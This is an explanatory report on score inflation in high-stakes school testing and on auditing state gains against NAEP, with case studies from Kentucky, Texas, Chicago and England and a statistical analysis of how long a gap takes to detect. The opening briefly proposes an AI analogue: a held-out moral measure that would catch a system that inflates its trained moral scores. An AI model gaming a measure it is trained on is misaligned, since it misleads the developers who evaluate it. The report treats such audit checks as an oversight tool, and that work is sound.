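# Audit testing as a check on score inflation, and whether a held-out moral indicator could do the same for an AI system

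## What is score inflation, and how does an audit test detect it?

Audit testing checks whether rising scores on a test reflect rising knowledge. It compares them with scores on a second test, called the audit test, which covers much the same subject matter but is low-stakes, meaning its results matter little to teachers and students. Most of the evidence comes from American public schools, which states judge largely by their students' scores on state reading and mathematics tests. These state tests are high-stakes because their results bring rewards or penalties for schools, teachers or students. If state scores climb for several years while audit scores barely move, something other than learning has probably driven the state scores up.

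A similar check might work on AI systems. A developer that trains a system to do well on one measure of moral behavior could keep a second measure out of the training and watch whether the two rise together. But the experience with such checks comes from schools, and it begins with the fact that tests are short.

### A score stands for a domain

Daniel Koretz, who studies educational testing at Harvard, has done much of the research on score inflation. In *Measuring Up* (2008), he imagines a magazine that hires student interns partly for their vocabularies. A typical high school student knows about 11,000 root words, according to a summary of his example in the education blogger Eduwonkette's *Why We Should Care About Test Score Inflation* (2008). The magazine can't ask about all of them, so it asks about 40, or roughly one in 275. Words such as "bath", which every applicant knows, and "epimysium",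 which almost nobody knows, wouldn't help it tell applicants apart. With 40 words of middling difficulty, such as "feckless", it gets a fairly good ranking of its applicants.

The magazine uses those 40 words to estimate an applicant's entire vocabulary. That vocabulary is the test's domain, the whole body of knowledge and skill that a test samples and that readers of the score take it to describe. For a state test, the domain might be everything the state means by eighth-grade mathematics. Because people use scores to draw conclusions about a domain, testing specialists apply the word "valid" to those conclusions and not to tests. Koretz points out that a good final exam in statistics can support the conclusion that a student has learned basic statistics and still be weak evidence about the student's mathematics in general. Validity differs from reliability, because a reliable test gives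 consistent results even if they are wrong, as a bathroom scale does when it always reads too high.

Sampling does little harm when the result has no consequences. In *What Does Educational Testing Really Tell Us?*, an interview with Eduwonkette (2008), Koretz compared a test to a political poll, which uses a small number of voters to represent the whole electorate. The poll works as long as nobody campaigns only among the voters who will be polled.

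Now suppose someone gets hold of the 40 words and teaches them to every applicant on the way to the test. An applicant who already knew 20 of the words now knows all 40, so their score doubles, while their vocabulary has grown by 20 words out of some 11,000. Applicants who paid attention to the lesson will beat those who did not, even if their vocabularies are smaller. Score inflation is the part of a rise in test scores that does not reflect improvement in what the test is meant to measure, and in this case it is nearly the whole rise. Nothing was wrong with the test or the 40 words. Koretz told Walsh (2017), in *When Testing Takes Over*, that scores in some school systems have risen three to six times as much as achievement.

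### Where the inflation comes from

Koretz lists seven kinds of test preparation. Three of them (teaching more effectively, teaching for more hours and getting students to work harder) produce real learning if schools do not overdo them. Score inflation comes from reallocation, coaching and cheating. He considers the seventh kind, aligning teaching with the state's standards, a form of reallocation.

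Reallocation means shifting class time and other resources toward what the test covers. Suppose a ninth-grade test shows that students are weak at solving basic equations, and their teachers spend more lessons on equations. That may be just what the state hoped for. But if the time comes from a topic that belongs to the domain but rarely appears on the test, the score will rise more than mastery of the domain does. The students really are better at equations, so the score misleads only when it is read as a measure of the rest of the domain.

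Koretz argues that a school can teach only worthwhile material and still inflate its scores, because even a test well matched to the state's standards leaves out most of the domain. He is responding to a common defense of teaching to the test, which is that a well-matched test is worth teaching to.

Coaching, in his usage, is instruction aimed at details of the test that have no importance of their own. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) gives an example from a preparation book for the tenth-grade exam in Massachusetts. Questions on the Pythagorean theorem generally have whole-number answers, so the book advises students to use two ratios, 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, and their multiples. A student who has memorized these can tell that a right triangle with short sides of 6 and 8 has a hypotenuse of 10, but a student who knows only the ratios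 can't solve one with short sides of 4 and 6. Unlike reallocation, this kind of coaching exaggerates what students know even about the topic on the test.

Cheating also inflates scores. A teacher who changes students' wrong answers to right ones after the exam raises their scores even though the students have learned nothing more.

Reallocation and coaching both depend on the test being predictable. Koretz told Eduwonkette that a teacher has to know something about this year's test to prepare students in a way that inflates scores, and old tests are usually a good guide to it. Cheaters don't need to predict the test if they have access to the questions or the answer sheets.

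Koretz and Béguin formalize this mechanism by treating a test score as a function of many "performance elements", a deliberately loose term for anything that affects the score or matters to the conclusion people draw from it. Each element *i* has a test weight, λᵢ, which is how much the score changes when performance on that element changes (formally, the partial derivative of the score), and an inference weight, wᵢ, which is how much the element matters to the conclusion. Many elements that matter to the conclusion never appear on the test, so their test weight is zero. Others, such as skill at eliminating wrong options in a multiple-choice question, raise the score but don't matter to the conclusion, so their inference weight is zero.

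Koretz and Béguin consider inference weights too vague to write down exactly. As a simplification, though, suppose that both sets of weights are known, that each set adds up to one, and that scores are plain weighted sums. If Δπᵢ is the improvement on element *i*, then

inflation = Σ (λᵢ − wᵢ) Δπᵢ.

When students improve by the same amount on every element, the sum is zero, and even a test with lopsided weights measures their progress correctly. Scores become inflated when improvement is concentrated on elements whose test weight exceeds their inference weight, and a school under pressure to raise scores has a strong incentive to focus on those elements.

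Two general laws describe the same problem outside education. Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. Goodhart's law comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart's work on monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, which says that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. In testing, the regularity at risk is the correlation between the parts of a domain that a test covers and the parts it omits. Students who are good at one part are usually good at the others, which lets a short test stand for a large domain, but pressure on the tested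 part weakens that link. Koretz and Béguin do not think Campbell's law is a reason to stop holding schools to account, since the net effect of accountability can still be strongly positive. But they think distortions as severe as those in the research call for a response, including better evaluation.

### Subtracting one gain from another

An audit compares gains on one test with gains on another test of the same domain, because inflated gains carry over much less than real ones. Students who have learned more geometry should do better on any reasonable geometry test, but students who have memorized the 3:4:5 triangle should do better mainly on tests that keep using it.

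A researcher making this comparison needs results from both tests for the same grade, subject, place and period. The tests will have different scales, so a rise of 20 points on one cannot be compared directly with a rise of 3.5 points on the other. The researcher therefore divides each rise by the test's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores spread around the average. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), a recent comparison of state and federal trends, uses the SD from the first year of each pair of years.

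Here is an invented case.

| Test | Average, first year | Average, last year | SD, first year | Gain in SD units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State test (high stakes) | 500 | 520 | 50 | 0.40 |
| Audit test (low stakes) | 240 | 243.5 | 35 | 0.10 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the gain of 0.40 SD on the state test moves the average student to about the 66th percentile of the first year's students. The gain of 0.10 SD on the audit test moves the same student only to about the 54th. A quarter of the improvement on the state test therefore carried over to the audit test, and the remaining 0.30 SD appeared on the state test alone.

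The other three quarters can be read as inflation only if the audit test is a fair measure of the same domain. A gap can have other causes, such as differences in content between the tests. The share that carries over also becomes meaningless when gains are tiny. If the state gain were 0.04 SD and the audit gain 0.05 SD, 125% of the improvement would have carried over. The gap alone is also not enough to distinguish between reallocation, coaching and cheating.

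Researchers compare gains rather than scores from a single year because many differences between two tests stay the same from year to year and so don't affect the gains. If the audit test is harder, for example, it is harder in both years. Students may not try very hard on a test they know has no consequences. Koretz and Béguin consider this less of a problem for trends than for a single year's scores, but still a possible one, because effort can change over time.

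### The usual audit test

In the United States, the audit test is most often the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test also known as the Nation's Report Card. According to Koretz and Béguin, researchers choose it because it is broad, it reflects some consensus about what schools should teach, and teachers rarely prepare students for it. A few studies have instead used a lower-stakes test that a district or state was already giving.

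NAEP tests only a sample of students. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs it, selects around 100 public schools in a state for each subject and grade, giving larger schools a higher chance of selection, and then picks students at random within each school. In a typical state, about 1,750 students take the test in each subject and grade. The sample size hardly depends on the size of the state. NCES's *2026 Sampling Memo* (2025) sets the same target for New Jersey, which has some 97,000 fourth-graders, as for Wyoming, which has fewer than 7,000.

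Those students also don't all answer the same questions. NAEP uses a design called matrix sampling, which the Alaska Department of Education explains in a guide. It divides a large pool of questions among many booklets and gives the booklets to different but equivalent groups of students. Each student sees a small part of the pool, but together the students cover the subject. This helps an audit because the questions cover more of the subject than a single test paper could, and a teacher would have far more material to predict.

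NAEP has no scores for individual students or schools. It reports on the nation, the states and some large urban districts, 26 of them in 2026. An audit with NAEP can therefore show that a state's gains look inflated, but not which schools inflated them. The size of the sample also limits how small a gap the audit can detect. Even if each round tested a simple random sample of 1,750 students from the whole state, the measured change between two rounds would typically be off by about 0.03 SD through chance alone. The true error is larger because students at the same school tend to resemble one another. The audit could clearly detect a gap of 0.30 SD, but it could not distinguish a gap of 0.03 SD from chance.

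State results in reading and mathematics cover grades 4 and 8 and normally come every two years, although three years separated the 2019 and 2022 rounds. Students took the test again in 2026. According to the Oregon Department of Education, those results will come out about a year after testing, later than usual, because NCES first has to link new test frameworks to the old ones.

NAEP can serve as a national audit only if states take part, and they must do so to receive certain federal funds. The No Child Left Behind Act, the 2001 rewrite of the main federal school law, required every state that accepts Title I funds, which support the schooling of disadvantaged children, to take part in NAEP's reading and mathematics tests every two years. The Congressional Research Service's *Educational Testing* notes that the federal government pays the costs. The Act also required states to run their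 own reading and mathematics tests in each of grades 3 to 8 by the 2005–06 school year, so states came to have both a high-stakes series and an audit series. Its successor, the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, kept the arrangement. A state's Title I plan must include an assurance that the state will participate in NAEP, and the Arizona Department of Education (2023) reproduces this clause for its schools.

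Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Participation in NAEP*, a district that receives Title I money must also take part if NCES selects it, and both states and districts must print the state's NAEP results on their annual report cards next to the national average. Individual students may decline. The NAEP statute in the U.S. Code also treats a state with an approved Title I plan as having agreed to the release of its results, so a state cannot withhold poor results.

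Other parts of the statute help keep the stakes low and the questions secret. Federal officials may not use NAEP to evaluate individual students or teachers, or to reward or punish students, teachers, schools or districts. NCES may withhold for ten years any questions it plans to reuse, and for longer if it needs them to protect long-term trends. Parents and members of the public can ask to see the questions, but only in a secure setting and without taking copies. Anyone who knowingly discloses the questions without authorization risks a fine or a felony charge. However, the ban on rewards and punishments binds only the federal government and does not list states among those it protects. Governors can still face press criticism for poor results, and reardon and colleagues describe NAEP's stakes for states and large districts as lower rather than absent.

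## What have audit tests found?

The American debate over score inflation began with John Jacob Cannell, a physician in West Virginia. He found it odd that the state's students scored above the national average on a standardized test when West Virginia did poorly on other measures of schooling. He surveyed the other states and reported in 1987 that elementary students in every state scored above the national average. This became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town on an American radio show where all the children are above average. Richard Phelps (2010) notes in *The Source of Lake Wobegon* that most researchers who looked into the finding agreed that it was real but disagreed about its cause.

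The tests Cannell studied were norm-referenced, meaning they compared students with a national sample who had taken the same test earlier. Every state can score above an old sample's average even without score inflation. Students across the country may have learned more since the publisher tested the sample, or the sample may have been unusually weak. But inflation was also possible, because districts could buy these tests off the shelf, give them without outside supervision, reuse the same form for years and score them themselves. Cannell had no gains on a second test for comparison, so he could not tell how much each cause contributed.

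### Kentucky and Texas

Kentucky allowed a more direct check. In 1992 it began a new testing program, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), and used the scores to reward and sanction schools. Koretz and Sheila Barron compared KIRIS with NAEP in a 1998 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Their main reading result, as given in *Gauging Growth* (Fuller, Wright and colleagues, 2007), was that fourth-grade scores on KIRIS rose by three quarters of a standard deviation between 1992 and 1994, while fourth-grade scores on NAEP did not change. A rise that large would move an average student to about the 77th percentile.

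Kentucky varied its test forms from year to year, and Fuller and colleagues conclude that teaching to the test can't fully explain the gap. But new questions can still be predictable in style and content. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey of the state's educators. Teachers credited the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

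Kentucky's reading scores on NAEP did rise later, between 1994 and 1998. Critics wondered whether the rise came from leaving more students with disabilities out of the 1998 sample. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded students with similar students who had taken the state's own reading test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. This later gain can't show that the KIRIS gains of 1992–94 were real, but it suggests that Kentucky's students were reading better by the end of the decade.

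Texas drew more attention, because politicians and journalists were calling its results the "Texas miracle". Students had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared TAAS with NAEP. In fourth-grade reading, gains on TAAS between 1994 and 1998 ranged from 0.31 to 0.49 SD across racial and ethnic groups. On NAEP they were about 0.13 to 0.15 SD, similar to the national gain.

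The mathematics results were more favorable to Texas. Fourth-graders gained between 0.25 and 0.43 SD on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, well above the national gain, although their TAAS gains were larger still. The TAAS figures run from 1994 to 1998, so the years do not match exactly. In eighth-grade mathematics, the NAEP gain was only slightly larger than the country's, while TAAS scores rose sharply.

The two tests also showed different trends in the gap between the average scores of white and Black students. The gap widened slightly on NAEP but shrank on TAAS, where by 1998 it was about half the size of the NAEP gap. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority students may have spent more time on narrow preparation for TAAS. TAAS may also have been too easy to register further improvement by the strongest students, which would narrow the gap artificially. But this would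 also hold down overall gains on TAAS, making the overall discrepancy between the two tests harder to explain.

The researchers had become interested in Texas because of a strange result from 20 of its schools. In spring 1997, about 2,000 fifth-graders took TAAS and then, a few weeks later, three tests with no stakes, two in science and one in mathematics. Schools that did well on one of the added tests generally did well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88 (a correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement). But the correlation between schools' average scores on TAAS mathematics and on the added mathematics test was 0.02. Among individual students it was 0.46, so the two tests had something in common. This pattern could arise if schools differed widely in how they prepared students for TAAS. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions, however, because the 20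 schools all came from one part of the state and were not a representative sample.

Their paper came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. Earlier that year, another RAND study, by David Grissmer and colleagues, had praised Texas for its results on NAEP itself. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* compares the two studies. They conflict less than they seem to, because Texas could do well on NAEP compared with states that had similar students, and make a large gain in fourth-grade mathematics, while TAAS still exaggerated the state's progress.

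### A city that raised the stakes

Kentucky and Texas introduced new tests and new pressures at about the same time, but Chicago had been giving its students the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a commercial test, for years before it attached serious consequences to the scores. From 1996–97, students in grades 3, 6 and 8 had to reach minimum scores in reading and mathematics to move up a grade. Schools where fewer than 15% of students met national norms in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs. In the first year, 71 elementary schools with more than 45,000 students went on probation.

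In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2002, revised for journal publication in 2005), the economist Brian Jacob used individual students' records going back to 1990 to project the trend from before the policy and look for a break in it. Scores on the Iowa test rose sharply above that trend, and by more than scores in other large Midwestern cities. Illinois also gave Chicago's students a low-stakes state exam, and scores on it did not show a similar jump.

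Jacob then looked at which questions students had improved on. In mathematics, the largest gains were in computation and number concepts, which the Iowa test emphasizes. Students improved little, if at all, at estimation, interpreting data and solving problems with several steps. In reading, they improved by about the same amount on every skill. Their reading gains were largest on questions near the end of the test, even after he allowed for difficulty. He takes this as a sign that students were trying harder for longer.

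Extra effort is hard to classify under the definition of score inflation. A student who stops guessing on the last ten questions of a reading test has not become a better reader, so the rise in the score exaggerates the rise in skill. Yet the new score may be more accurate, because last year's score understated the student's skill.

Teachers also placed more students in special education, which could exempt them from normal score reporting, and held more students back in grades that the promotion rule did not cover. Scores rose more slowly in science and social studies, where the stakes were low, than in reading and mathematics.

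### Comparing many states

These cases may be unusual. Klein and colleagues studied Texas because its gains already looked suspicious, and a researcher who investigates only suspicious gains will find a lot of inflation. Studies of several states at once are less prone to this problem.

In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob (2007) found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems. According to reardon and colleagues, gains on the state tests exceeded gains on NAEP by an average of 0.08 SD over two years across the four states Jacob examined in the 1990s.

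He also went through the Texas results question by question. On some NAEP questions, students write out their answers or can use calculators or rulers, but these differences did not account for the larger gains on TAAS. Among fourth-graders, differences in the skills covered and the question formats did explain the gap, which fits the idea that students got better at the skills TAAS tested, in the format it used. Among eighth-graders, the same differences could not explain the trends, so comparing the content of two tests doesn't always reveal why their results diverge.

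*Discrepancies Between Score Trends from NAEP and State Tests* (Ho, 2007) had a much wider scope and also addressed a flaw in most public comparisons. These comparisons use the percentage of students who reach a passing score called "proficient", and changes in that percentage depend heavily on where the passing score is set. *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends* (Thiessen, Magda and Ho, 2008) illustrates this with simulated scores from two years of one test. Using the same scores each time, the share of students who pass rises from 63% to 84% if the passing score is 500, stays at 26% if it is 700, and falls from 5% to 2% if it is 800.

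Ho instead estimated the probability, *P*, that a randomly chosen student from the later year outscores a randomly chosen student from the earlier one. If nothing has changed, *P* is 50%. Stretching or squeezing the test's scale makes no difference to *P*, because it leaves the order of the scores alone. He then converted *P* into a number that reads roughly like a gain in SD units:

V = √2 × Φ⁻¹(P),

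where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching point on a standard bell curve. In the simulated example, *P* is about 61%, which gives a gain of 0.40.

Ho could make this comparison in 82 of 200 possible cases, where a case is one subject and grade in one state from 2003 to 2005. The 82 cases came from 26 states. Many states had changed their tests or passing scores, did not test the right grade, or published too little data. The average gain was 0.115 SD on the state tests and 0.031 SD on NAEP, a gap of about 0.08 SD. With gains of this size, a randomly chosen student from 2005 would outscore one from 2003 about 53% of the time on the state test and 51% of the time on NAEP. The state trend was more positive than the NAEP trend in 62 of the 82 cases, including 21 in which state scores rose while NAEP scores fell.

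The gap was statistically significant for reading in both grades and for eighth-grade mathematics, but not for fourth-grade mathematics. Random error in the state tests probably made the overall gap look a little smaller than it was. On the other hand, some states test English in general while NAEP tests only reading, and a few test in the fall rather than the spring. Ho warns against assuming that one test is right and the other wrong.

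Thiessen and colleagues extended the series to 2007. The average gap in favor of the state tests fell from 0.084 SD for 2003–05 to 0.040 SD for 2005–07. States with large gaps in the first period did not tend to have large gaps in the second. This is partly expected, because an unusually high or low result in 2005 would push the two gaps in opposite directions. Still, it is a reason not to accuse a state of inflation based on one two-year comparison. For the years since 2009, reardon and colleagues put the average two-year gap at about 0.05 SD, again in favor of the state tests.

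Fuller and colleagues examined fourth-grade results from 1992 to 2006 to see what had changed under the No Child Left Behind Act. The gap between the percentages of students whom states and NAEP counted as proficient had grown since 2001. In Alabama in 2003, 77% of fourth-graders were proficient readers by the state's standard and 22% by NAEP's. Such a gap mostly reflects an easier passing score, so it is not itself inflation. The NAEP trends are more useful. The share of fourth-graders proficient in reading was 31% in 2002, 2003 and 2005, while mathematics scores kept rising but more slowly than before. The reading results gave little support to President Bush's claim at the time that the law was already raising achievement.

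### England's primary schools

England had a similar dispute without an equivalent of NAEP, because the government had disbanded its monitoring body, the Assessment of Performance Unit, in 1990. Eleven-year-olds take national tests at the end of primary school. The government publishes each school's results, and inspectors use them. The share of students who reached the expected level rose from 48% to 75% in English and from 44% to 72% in mathematics between 1995 and 2000, then stopped rising.

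Tymms (2004), in *Are standards rising in English primary schools?*, audited the official test scores against ten other sources covering nearly half a million pupils. These sources included tests that schools used for their own monitoring, local authorities' reading tests and several research projects. He converted the results to a common scale on which one standard deviation is 15 points. Official scores had risen by about 2 points a year in both English and mathematics, while scores on the independent tests had risen by an average of 0.77 points a year in reading and 1.54 in mathematics. Based on the independent tests, about 58% of pupils should have reached the expected level in English in 2000, not the official 75%, and 64% in mathematics, not 72%.

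The audit was far from perfect, because some samples were not representative of the country and the mathematics results varied a lot. An international study found no significant change in English students' mathematics between 1995 and 1999. In English, the independent tests covered reading but not writing, which is part of the official score and seems to have improved more than reading.

Some of the excess in English arose because the test became easier, not because of anything teachers did. Alf Massey and colleagues, commissioned by the government's test regulator, the Qualifications and Curriculum Authority, gave the 1996 and 1999 tests to equivalent groups of children in Northern Ireland, who had not followed England's curriculum. Results were about 0.34 SD higher on the 1999 English test than on the 1996 one, so a given level had become easier to reach. The mathematics test had not become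 easier. *Proof of rising standards* (Budge, 2000) reported the same conclusion about mathematics from a separate study.

Tymms traces the slippage in English to how officials set the passing scores. Each year they tried to match only the previous year's standard, so small errors could add up. Around 2000 they began checking against several earlier years, and he thinks this largely explains why scores suddenly stopped rising. He also suspects that teaching to the test played a part.

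Tymms took his case to the Statistics Commission, a publicly funded watchdog. The Commission agreed in *Measuring standards in English primary schools* (2005) that the results had substantially overstated a real improvement. According to TES, a newspaper for teachers, it attributed most of the rise to drilling for the tests but rejected Tymms's proposal to stop using them to monitor standards. The education department tried unsuccessfully to change the Commission's mind. By May, according to TES (2005), the regulator had conceded that the gains in English might be exaggerated. BBC News' *Who says standards have not risen?* (2007) describes Tymms as a long-standing skeptic of the official results, but the regulator made its concession despite having good reason to defend them.

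The table below puts the comparisons with figures for both tests on one scale. The last column is the audit gain divided by the high-stakes gain.

| Comparison | High-stakes gain (SD) | Audit gain (SD) | Share that carried over | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, grade 4 reading, 1992–94 | 0.75 | 0 | 0% | Fuller and colleagues |
| Texas, grade 4 reading, 1994–98, white students | 0.31 | 0.13 | 42% | Fuller and colleagues |
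| Texas, same test, Black students | 0.49 | 0.14 | 29% | Fuller and colleagues |
| Texas, same test, Latino students | 0.39 | 0.14 | 36% | Fuller and colleagues |
| 26 states, reading and mathematics, 2003–05 | 0.115 | 0.031 | 27% | Ho |
| England, English (audit of reading only), 1995–2000 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 37% | Tymms |
| England, mathematics, 1995–2000 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 70% | Tymms |

### Did accountability also produce real learning?

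A gain on the audit test may have causes other than the high-stakes test. Texas students' reading scores on NAEP rose, for example, but so did scores elsewhere. To find out whether accountability causes learning, a researcher has to use NAEP scores as the outcome instead of high-stakes scores, and estimate what the NAEP scores would have been without the policy.

In a 2011 study, Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob used NAEP scores to test whether the No Child Left Behind Act worked. The law applied to every state at once, so they couldn't compare states with and without it. But many states already had their own systems for rewarding and punishing schools, and the law changed less in those states. Dee and Jacob compared them with states that had no such system before the law. If the law worked, NAEP scores should have risen further above their earlier trend in the states without a prior system.

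"The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement" (Dee and Jacob, 2011) compared NAEP trends in states that already had school accountability policies before the law with trends in states that did not. It estimated that the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by a little over 0.2 SD by 2007. It found some evidence of improvement in eighth-grade mathematics, especially among low-achieving students, and none in reading in either grade. Coaching for a state test can't easily produce a gain like the fourth-grade one on NAEP. The estimate depends on the two groups of states otherwise continuing along their earlier trends.

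Texas also made its best showing on NAEP in fourth-grade mathematics, where Ho found no significant gap. Education Next's *The Accountability Plateau* points out that fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP jumped when Texas, and later the whole country, introduced accountability with consequences. It adds that correlation is not causation, and that growth in Texas nearly stopped after 2005. *Are More Stringent NCLB State Accountability Systems Associated with Better Student Outcomes?* found inconsistent results on NAEP for 2003 and 2005. The case for real gains is therefore good in fourth-grade mathematics and much weaker in reading.

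Test scores can be inflated even when students are learning more. Fourth-graders in Texas improved in mathematics in the 1990s, but TAAS, the state test, overstated the gain. An official who relied on TAAS alone would have overrated the policy, though it would also have been a mistake to dismiss the gain as a fraud.

### Is the cause high stakes or poor security?

Phelps accepts that scores became inflated in the 1980s, but he argues that the cause was lax test security rather than high stakes, the usual explanation. His best evidence is that all but one of Cannell's tests were low-stakes by today's definition, since no law attached consequences to the scores. Researchers could call them high-stakes only by counting newspaper coverage as a consequence, which would make nearly every large testing program high-stakes.

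Phelps also tests the usual explanation, that high stakes cause inflation, against Cannell's data. If it were right, he reasons, inflation should be greater in states with high-stakes programs and in grades close to a high-stakes exam, such as a graduation test. He finds neither pattern. The states with the most inflation were those whose students generally did poorly on achievement tests, whether or not they had a high-stakes program. Cannell himself had blamed cheating and poor security, and his second report, in 1989, included a survey of test security in all 50 states. Phelps complains that later researchers cited Cannell's numbers but ignored his explanation.

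The objection is persuasive as a reading of Cannell. It also exposes a weakness in the comparisons with NAEP, because NAEP differs from state tests in security as well as in stakes. Outsiders give NAEP, and teachers don't see the questions beforehand, whereas Texas teachers gave TAAS to their own students. A gap between scores on the two tests could come from either difference.

Phelps lists only three main pieces of evidence for the usual explanation: Cannell's reports, a 1991 study of one school district, and score patterns in an early federal program. Chicago is harder for him to explain because students there took the Iowa test both before and after 1996, and their scores broke from the earlier trend when the stakes rose. Security that had been poor all along can't explain that timing. Jacob and the economist Steven Levitt found that cheating in Chicago's classrooms increased substantially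 under the new policy, but they estimated that it could explain only an extremely small part of the gains. In mathematics, students made large gains in computation and almost none in estimation, which also looks more like the result of a change in teaching than of altered answer sheets.

The evidence from England also counts against the strong form of his claim, though less clearly. Officials there wrote new tests every year, kept them under strict security and had outsiders mark them, and the results still overstated the improvement. But part of the overstatement came from slipping standards, not from security failures or teachers' responses to pressure.

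Stakes and poor security can work together to inflate scores, because stakes give people a reason to raise them and poor security gives them an easy way to do it. Phelps's own account also depends on a motive, since he says superintendents and principals wanted good scores to advertise even though their tests had no formal stakes. Better security would have stopped many of the abuses Cannell described, but it would not have stopped teachers in Chicago from spending more time on computation.

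## How much of the gap between two tests is inflation?

State tests and NAEP continued to give different results after the studies of the 1990s and 2000s. The fullest measurement of the gap comes from reardon and colleagues, who compared two-year changes on the two kinds of test between 2009 and 2024. They covered reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8, in all 50 states and Washington, DC. They left the 2019–2022 change out of their averages because it spans three years and scores moved unusually far during the pandemic.

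Since 2015, state test scores have risen by an average of 0.029 SD every two years while NAEP scores have fallen by 0.018 SD, which produces the average gap of about 0.05 SD every two years. The researchers use the gap to describe how the trends differ and do not attribute it to any one cause. They note that it is consistent with score inflation, but also with a welcome shift in teaching toward what the state tests cover.

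A state's results are comparable over time only while the state keeps the same scale and passing scores. About 64% of the state series stayed comparable from one NAEP round to the next, but only 17% did between 2013 and 2015, when many states introduced new tests for the Common Core, a set of shared standards. Because an unnoticed change of test could look like inflation, the researchers rechecked the states' documents wherever the state and NAEP trends differed by more than 0.15 SD. They also included cases with small differences, and read the documents without knowing which cases were which. They found a few changed tests, all among the cases with large differences.

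### Separating real change from error

The researchers model each observed change as a true change plus an error. NAEP's main error is sampling error, which arises because a different set of students would have produced a slightly different average. NAEP publishes the size of this error. The researchers take the variation in NAEP changes across states, subtract the part that sampling error would create, and treat the rest as variation in true changes. Reliability is the share of the total variation that comes from true changes. For two-year NAEP changes since 2015 it was only about 0.45, so more than half of the variation between states was noise.

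State tests have hardly any sampling error, since nearly every student takes them, but they have linking error. A state writes new questions each year and repeats some old ones to put the new form on the old scale. A different choice of repeated questions would have produced a slightly different scale. The researchers found no state that reported the size of this error, so they estimated it from the differences between grades. If a state's mathematics scores rise by 0.10 SD in grade 5 and fall by 0.02 SD in grade 6, some of that difference is real and some comes from linking two separate tests. NAEP shows roughly how much trends in different grades really differ, and the researchers subtracted that amount. The remainder implies a linking error of about 0.055 to 0.063 SD in a two-year change, which is larger than NAEP's sampling error of about 0.045 SD.

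State trends are therefore only a little more reliable than NAEP trends, at 0.49 to 0.61. Linking error also hides some of the agreement between the tests. The true changes on the two tests appear to correlate at 0.58 when linking error is left out of the model, but at 0.74 to 0.83 with a realistic allowance for it, so states that improve more on one test usually improve more on the other.

A high correlation does not rule out inflation. If every state inflated its scores by the same 0.05 SD, the correlation could be perfect and the gap would remain. Linking error can't explain the average gap, because it should lower a state's trend about as often as it raises it, so most of the error should cancel out over the 628 pairs of changes in the study.

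### How long it takes to detect an average gap

In a single state, these errors do not cancel out. Suppose the gap grows at the average rate of 0.05 SD every two years. NAEP's error stays at about 0.045 SD however long the interval, because it depends only on the samples in the first and last rounds. The gap is about one standard error (the typical size of a chance error) after two years, two standard errors after four years, and four standard errors after eight. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they rule out chance, so four years would be enough.

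That calculation ignores linking error in the state test. The last column of the table includes it, assuming that each year's link adds a new, independent error, so the total error grows as the series gets longer.

| Years | Expected gap (SD) | Gap in standard errors, NAEP error only | Gap in standard errors, with linking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.6–0.7 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 2.2 | 1.0–1.1 |
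| 8 | 0.20 | 4.4 | 1.5–1.7 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 6.7 | 1.9–2.1 |

The time needed for the gap to reach two standard errors grows from about four years to between 11 and 14. Few state tests last that long. If a random third of them changed between each NAEP round and the next, only about one in five would last eight years and fewer than one in ten would last twelve. A state with average inflation could easily replace its test before anyone had shown that its scores were inflated, and the comparison would have to start again.

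The real gap also does not grow steadily. It averaged 0.068 SD across the states in 2009–11, 0.009 SD in 2011–13 and 0.055 SD in 2017–19, so an auditor who looked only at 2011–13 would have found almost no gap.

NAEP and the state tests overlap in two subjects and two grades, so each state has four gaps, and averaging them shortens the wait. If the errors in the four gaps are independent, the average gap reaches two standard errors after about four years, even with linking error. The auditor can then say that the state's scores are rising too fast, but not in which subject or grade.

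reardon and colleagues offer another way to reduce error, which is to combine the state's trend with its NAEP trend. This cuts the typical error in the estimated NAEP change from 0.047 to 0.027 SD, because even a test with inflated scores carries some information about real progress. But the method suits monitoring better than auditing. It assumes that the state's trend is related to its NAEP trend in the usual way, so an unusually inflated state gain would pull up the very estimate that was supposed to check it.

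Severe inflation is much easier to detect. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) reports that scores on New York's eighth-grade mathematics test rose by more than half a standard deviation between 2005 and 2009, while the state's NAEP scores rose by less than 0.1 SD. That gap is at least four standard errors wide, even with linking error included. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap that large, but factors other than inflation could have contributed to it.

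### Passing rates and missing students

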